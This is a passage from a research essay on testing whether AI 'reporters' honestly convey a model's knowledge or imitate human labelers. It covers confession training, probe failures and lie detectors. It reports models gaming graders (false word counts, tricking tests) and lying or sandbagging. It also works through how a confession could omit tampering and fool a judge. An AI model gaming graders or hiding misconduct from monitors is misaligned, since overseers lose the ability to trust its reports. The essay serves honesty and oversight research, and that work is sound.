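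Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks might expose lies, assuming that consistency is easier when telling the truth. For a reporter, the result could be the opposite. A direct translator for Leela would repeat Leela's contradictory ratings and fail the check, while a human simulator that imitates a sensible grandmaster would pass because it would give a position and its mirror image the same assessment. The experimenter therefore has to compare the reporter's inconsistency with the player's, rather than simply reward consistency.

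These failures also matter if an engine supplies the answer key, since an engine that contradicts itself is wrong in at least one case. Databases contain the exact result for chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, and a longer search reduces the problem for other positions.

Christiano had hoped that adding consistency checks during training would make honest reporting the easiest way to pass them all. A small experiment by Fluri and colleagues counts slightly against this. They asked GPT-4 to forecast events, and in 10.9% of cases the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. Prompting the model to consider both versions of the question cut this to 2.9%. But contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8%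 to 68.6%. Fluri and colleagues prompted a model that is now old and did not train it, so training on many checks could still turn out differently.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a stricter check on answers than a game engine does. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before, so a mathematician can know that a proof is valid without understanding it.

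Models now produce proofs that nobody had found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computation. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but no outside group had verified the claims as a whole.

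A conjecture that turns out to be false makes a good decisive item. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts that in May 2026 the company shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Labelers who trusted Erdős would have said that the conjecture was true. Experimenters could hide the disproof from the labelers, ask a reporter trained on their answers whether the conjecture is true, and check its response against the Lean proof or expert review.

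The proof is also unusually good evidence that the model knows whether the conjecture is true, but the model may know this only after hours of work. If the experimenter asks the reporter before the search begins, the model may know no more than a mathematician, and a conventional answer could be its honest best guess. The reporter therefore needs access to the model's state at the end of the search.

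Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not match the English version. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, acknowledges this risk in its own set of 68 problems. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of them in Lean, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. Those passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that errors may remain. If the labelers and the reporter misread a formal statement in the same way, Lean will accept the proof and nobody will notice the mistake.

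Most of the October results also lacked a formal proof at first. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An experimenter could ask a reporter whether each unchecked proof is correct, then check its answers against the formal versions as they appear. The most useful cases would be flawed proofs that expert readers had accepted. Even then, a wrong "yes" would be dishonest only if the model had noticed the flaw.

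No checker verifies the model's account of how it found a proof, and the proof can be valid even if the account is entirely wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results, which included Lean proofs and a model-written document reconstructing how each proof came together. OpenAI did not publish the reasoning behind it.

The October release includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, citing Scientific American, reports that OpenAI did not publish them this time. Because the model is unreleased,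 only OpenAI could run a reporter experiment on these results. If it kept the full reasoning, it could check a claim such as "I first tried induction" against that text, though the text may omit part of what led the model to the proof.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but each expert can rule out some of the options. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments alone.

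Each question has K options, and a different specialist is responsible for each. The experimenter picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether their option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out that option. Because the choice is random, the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. So when the model is wrong, it has a 1 in (K − 1) chance of having chosen the excluded option. If q is the share of questions on which it avoids that option, its estimated accuracy is

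A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

An exclusion, a label that only rules out one option, contains less information than an ordinary label. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the experimenter needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy with four options, about 386 exclusions give the same precision as 100 ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues report that the estimates worked on standard benchmarks, including medical and financial ones.

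The estimate gives an average and leaves most individual answers ungraded, which makes decisive items hard to score. Exclusions can still help when a specialist rules out the labeler's answer, because the experimenter then knows the labeler is wrong without knowing the right answer, and can count how often the reporter repeats the labeler's error. Some of those cases will be mistakes the model shares, so the count must be compared with a separate measurement of m(x).

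A specialist's "no" is also a human judgement, unlike a game result or a Lean proof. If the model recognizes a heart disease in a form that cardiologists don't know, a cardiologist will confidently exclude the right answer. If specialists wrongly excluded the right answer on 2% of the questions they ruled on, a perfect model would appear only 94% accurate with four options. These errors would fall on exactly the questions where the model knows more than people do.

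### Knowledge that may have no words

A developer who has an engine or a proof checker can use it directly and has little need to ask the model. An honest reporter would be most valuable on questions that no such tool can answer. Experimenters can only imitate that situation by withholding known answers during training, because they still need answers to score every test question.

A reporter may also fail because people have no words for what the model has learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes can recover many human chess concepts from the network, even though AlphaZero trained without human games. For questions about those concepts, a reporter has both the information and the words to express it.

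The concepts taught to the grandmasters are less convenient because they are hard to describe precisely. Schut and colleagues describe one as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, which fits many chess plans. They say that their descriptions may not capture the ideas fully, and that a really new concept may need a new term. An equally vague answer from a reporter could mean that it is withholding information or that English doesn't allow a more precise answer.

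The experimenter can give the reporter an easier task than describing the concept, such as picking out which of several positions call for the same plan. The inequalities that define the concept would provide the answer key, while amateur labelers would probably group the positions by how they look. A reporter that grouped them as AlphaZero does would have access to the concept, even without a name for it. If it grouped them by appearance, it might be imitating the amateurs, or AlphaZero might represent the concept in a form that guides its moves but that the reporter can't read.

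## Other explanations for a reporter's answers, and the controls for them

Suppose the labelers believe that a country's largest city is its capital, and a reporter trained on their answers gives Ankara as the capital of Turkey. On this decisive question, the reporter has given the model's answer. It may report whatever the model knows, or it may give Ankara only because that answer appeared in thousands of geography quizzes in the model's training data. If the reporter gives Istanbul, it may be copying the labelers or picking the most famous city. The translator and simulator shares measure only how often the reporter gives each kind of answer, so the experimenter needs comparisons in which these explanations predict different shares.

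### Honest answers in the pretraining text

Christiano's main worry about his translation experiment was that language models are trained on many honest answers about French sentences. He noted in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that the training text has nothing similar for convincing bluffs, so a model may learn to report honestly more easily here than on a subject that no person understands. He thought experimenters could leave this problem until they had a positive result, because such a result would surprise him even with this advantage.

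The bias can also favor wrong answers. The training text repeats many popular misconceptions, so a model may give one without predicting what its labelers would say. Either way, the experimenter should ask the model the test questions before training the reporter. If the model already gives its best guess on 85% of the decisive items before that training, and the trained reporter does so on 86%, the training explains almost none of the result.

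Pretraining may also explain wrong answers that look like concealment. This possibility came up in a debate about an OpenAI training method. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finishes a task and then writes a separate report, a "confession", on whether it followed its instructions. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward it got for the task, so it loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

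The hypothesis is that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests on a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. But even if a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

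In one experiment, Barak and colleagues used a judge that was bad at counting, on tasks that required a set number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge got worse at catching violations during training. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. These cases are much like decisive items, since the judge accepts a count that the confession contradicts.

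A commenter on the post did not expect this to hold for misbehavior that people would struggle to notice. When asked about it, the AI may say what a person would conclude from signals that are easy to measure. It might do so because it is scheming, or innocently, because pretraining and later training against easy signals taught it to answer that way. If it says "this is fine", checking that answer is as hard as checking the original work. The commenter thought confession training would still help while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with.

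A member of the confessions team replied that a model that can't predict the judge perfectly is safer admitting what it did, because it can supply the evidence. The commenter answered with an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. A confession that lists a few minor faults and omits the tampering succeeds 99.9% of the time, while a full confession succeeds 95%.

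The team member said they were trying judges with more computing time and heavy penalties for leaving out tampering. In the example, if a misunderstood confession gets no reward, the penalty would have to exceed 49 times the normal reward before a full confession earned more reward.

Another reply suggested that language models may be robust to bad ratings because training mostly strengthens personas they already have, including an honest one. The objection was that labelers' mistakes are systematic, not just random, so training favors the simulator, as in the vault. The exchange didn't settle how much stronger the honest persona was to begin with.

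### Changing what the labeler can see

Another suggestion from the same discussion was to vary the situations so that the AI never knows exactly how people will evaluate it. A simulator then has to guess what they can see, while an honest reporter doesn't. As a control in the two-camera vault, experimenters could tell the reporter on some questions that the labeler has a third, unblocked camera. A direct translator's answer about the diamond stays the same. If the answer changes from "there" to "gone", the reporter was using the labeler's view, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intent to deceive.

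A model may also fail to confess out of ignorance. Barak and colleagues found that models more often fail to confess when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they broke it intentionally.

More confessions don't necessarily mean more honesty either, because training might only have made the model more willing to admit things. Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, noted in a comment that the grader seemed to prefer long confessions, and that a long confession gives a judge more sentences to read as an admission. If this explanation is right, confessions should also become more common when the model has done nothing wrong. Barak and colleagues' comparison shows that training had only a minor effect in those cases, which counts against the explanation, although the figures pool all their evaluations. A reporter experiment needs the same check, on questions where the surprising answer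 is false.

### Features that are neither the truth nor the labeler's answer

A reporter may track something that the experimenter never thought about. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of training a probe without labels. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations once with "Yes" attached (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The probe p gives each version a probability, and training minimizes

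loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The hope was that few features besides truth would meet both conditions.

For any yes/no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let f be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe assigns p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f, the first term becomes (f − f)² = 0, and the second is zero because either f or 1 − f is 0. The probe gets a loss of zero even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training would find them.

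Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that a probe can detect a feature of the prompt other than the one it is meant to find. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes that had identified positive reviews well fell to 50% accuracy, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

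That looks like a human simulator, but the researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether two words in the prompt match. Alice's opinion and the proposed answer each contain "positive" or "negative".

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Alice sorts texts by topic and always mislabels the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but she states no opinion on the test text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) could not reproduce this on Mistral-7B, where most CCS probes were accurate in every setting. So the evidence that probes pick up an unstated opinion is much weaker than the evidence that they pick up a word in the prompt.

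The probes in each experiment differed only in their random starting values. Averaging their results would make them look like one reporter that sides with Alice half the time, so an experimenter should report each run separately.

### Added features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods. Some put examples in the model's prompt. In one of these, "bootstrapped" prompting, the model labels the examples itself over several rounds. The other methods are probes, including CCS, a probe trained on an easy labeled dataset, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The researchers also ran random probes as a floor, and probes and prompts with correct labels as a ceiling.

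They first gave the methods a competing feature to latch on to:

| What the prompt asks | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two solutions to a math problem is right? | A professor's supposed answer | Most methods lose more than 10 percentage points |
| Same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stay within 5 points |
| Same | One solution in the past or future tense | Most stay within 2 points |
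| Is this political statement factually correct? | Whether it leans left | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes follow the leaning more closely |
| Is this comment sexually explicit? | Whether it is toxic | All except bootstrapped prompting follow toxicity about as closely or more |

A reporter that follows the professor might be simulating a person. A reporter that judges toxicity when asked about sexual content is answering a different question, but it would still get a high simulator share if the labelers' mistakes happened to fall on toxic comments.

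The researchers also varied the mix of training examples. In one dataset, the task is to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the probe trained on the easy dataset instead of these sequences. It scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. On the math problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong.

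In the command dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a detector could partly succeed by recognizing that model's style. The summary post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes the low scores on balanced data to features such as answer length.

For questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions. A good method should give the opinions scores in the middle. They measured this as

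relative confidence = ½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores)

where each kind of question makes up half of the mixture. If the math scores are all +1 or −1 in equal numbers and the opinions all score 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions are also +1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that did well on the math. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. A confident answer from a reporter is therefore weak evidence that the model has a best guess at all, and a test should include questions that nobody could answer.

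The researchers tried two improvements. One combined up to 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with the group or by their scores on the easy dataset. The other trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably. For example, ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political leaning but not toxicity. The study did not cover fine-tuned reporters, which may behave differently.

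If the experimenter can name a competing feature, the best control is to balance it. Suppose there are 200 decisive items with two possible answers, and the model's answer is better punctuated on 160 of them. A reporter that chooses answers only by punctuation gets a translator share of 80%. If the items are balanced, with 100 of each kind, it gets 50%, scoring 100% on one half and 0% on the other. A reporter that mixes the model's answers with the labeler's would score about 50% on each half.

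### Reporters that fit only their training setting

A reporter can also learn a pattern that holds only for the training questions. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples of truthful and lying answers from open-weight models in 12 settings. The lies included false statements under pressure, pretended inability, agreement with a user's mistakes, and made-up reasons for an answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma models to report whether they had lied, training them on half of the types of lie and testing them on the other half.

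AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the model without any training. More varied training data did not help. Just prompting a larger model often worked better, and one with 235 billion parameters reached 0.98 to 0.99.

How well the detectors transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay.

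Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The model may not have access to the cause of its own answer, so a reason it invents would be a guess rather than a lie. Some of the labeled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Finally, a role in the prompt may change what the model believes, which would make the label wrong. The labels were noisy, since a review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

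None of these explanations involves simulating a labeler. The corresponding control for a reporter is to test it on a different kind of question and in a different format, and to compare its score with that of a prompted model that had no reporter training. If the translator share falls on the new questions, the experimenter should check whether the simulator share has risen or whether the answers match neither party.

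### A protocol that crosses facts with errors

The following protocol illustrates how to combine these controls, and is not a published experiment. Each question asks which of four cities has a company's head office. All four cities are in the same country, and one is always that country's largest city.

| | Errors by a rule | Errors by weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained facts | Real companies. The labeler names the largest city for every bank. | Real companies. The labels are the majority answer of five small models. |
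| Implanted facts | Invented companies, with the same rule | Invented companies. The small models see only a few of the documents. |

The documents about the invented companies describe staff, buildings and deliveries that reveal the city, but they never state the answer. A separate task, such as planning a visitor's train journey to the head office, tests whether the model knows the city. The experimenter keeps only the companies the model gets right on this task, and adjusts the labelers so that about 70% of the labels in every cell are correct.

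Each cell then gets four versions of the training labels:

- **Labeler's labels:** the main condition, with the labeler's regular mistakes.
- **Shuffled labeler:** the same number of mistakes, but on randomly chosen companies and with randomly chosen wrong cities.
- **True labels:** the correct city every time.
- **Random labels:** any of the four cities, whatever the question.

All the reporters face the same decisive items, about companies that were not in their training data, and the experimenter always scores them against the original labeler. With errors by a rule, the explanations predict the following translator and simulator shares, assuming that a reporter with nothing to go on guesses at random:

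| Explanation | Real companies, labeler's labels | Invented companies, labeler's labels | Invented companies, shuffled labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Simulator of the labeler | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| Answers remembered from pretraining | 100%, 0% | 25%, 25% | 25%, 25% |
| Preference for the largest city | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
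| Fit to this kind of question | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

The simulator's shares reverse when the experimenter shuffles the mistakes, because the correct city is then the most likely label for every company. The shares of a reporter that tends to name the largest city don't change, and it also names that city for companies other than banks, where the labeler would have been right. The experimenter can tell a direct translator from a reporter that only fits this kind of question only by asking about something else, such as who founded each company. The shares of the reporter that only fits this kind of question should then fall to about 25% each.

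A simulator should copy a smaller share of the labeler's mistakes when the labeler is a small model than when it is a rule, because small models' mistakes are harder to predict. If a reporter copies 80% of the rule's mistakes and 20% of the small models', it probably copies whatever it can predict, and its better result with the small models is not a sign of honesty. A direct translator should do equally well with both.

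Training the reporter on true labels shows the highest translator share it could reach. If that share is 95% on real companies but 60% on invented ones, the implanted facts are harder to report, perhaps because the model holds them less firmly, and a share of 55% on invented companies under the labeler's labels is close to the maximum. Training on random labels teaches only the format, so a high translator share after a short run means that the model would have answered honestly anyway.

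To test the pretraining explanation more directly, the experimenter trains a second copy of the model on documents that also contain interviews in which experts answer the head-office question, while keeping the number of mentions of each city the same. Any rise in the translator share then comes from training on honest answers. But even the first copy was trained on such answers about real companies, and may generalize from them to invented ones. Avoiding this requires a subject that no human has written about, such as a newly invented game.

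The full design has 16 conditions with five random seeds each, for a total of 80 training runs. A smaller first experiment would use only invented companies and labeler errors that follow a rule, and would train separate reporters on the labeler's labels, shuffled labels and true labels. Those 15 runs are enough to separate the first four explanations in the table, and testing the fifth requires only new test questions.
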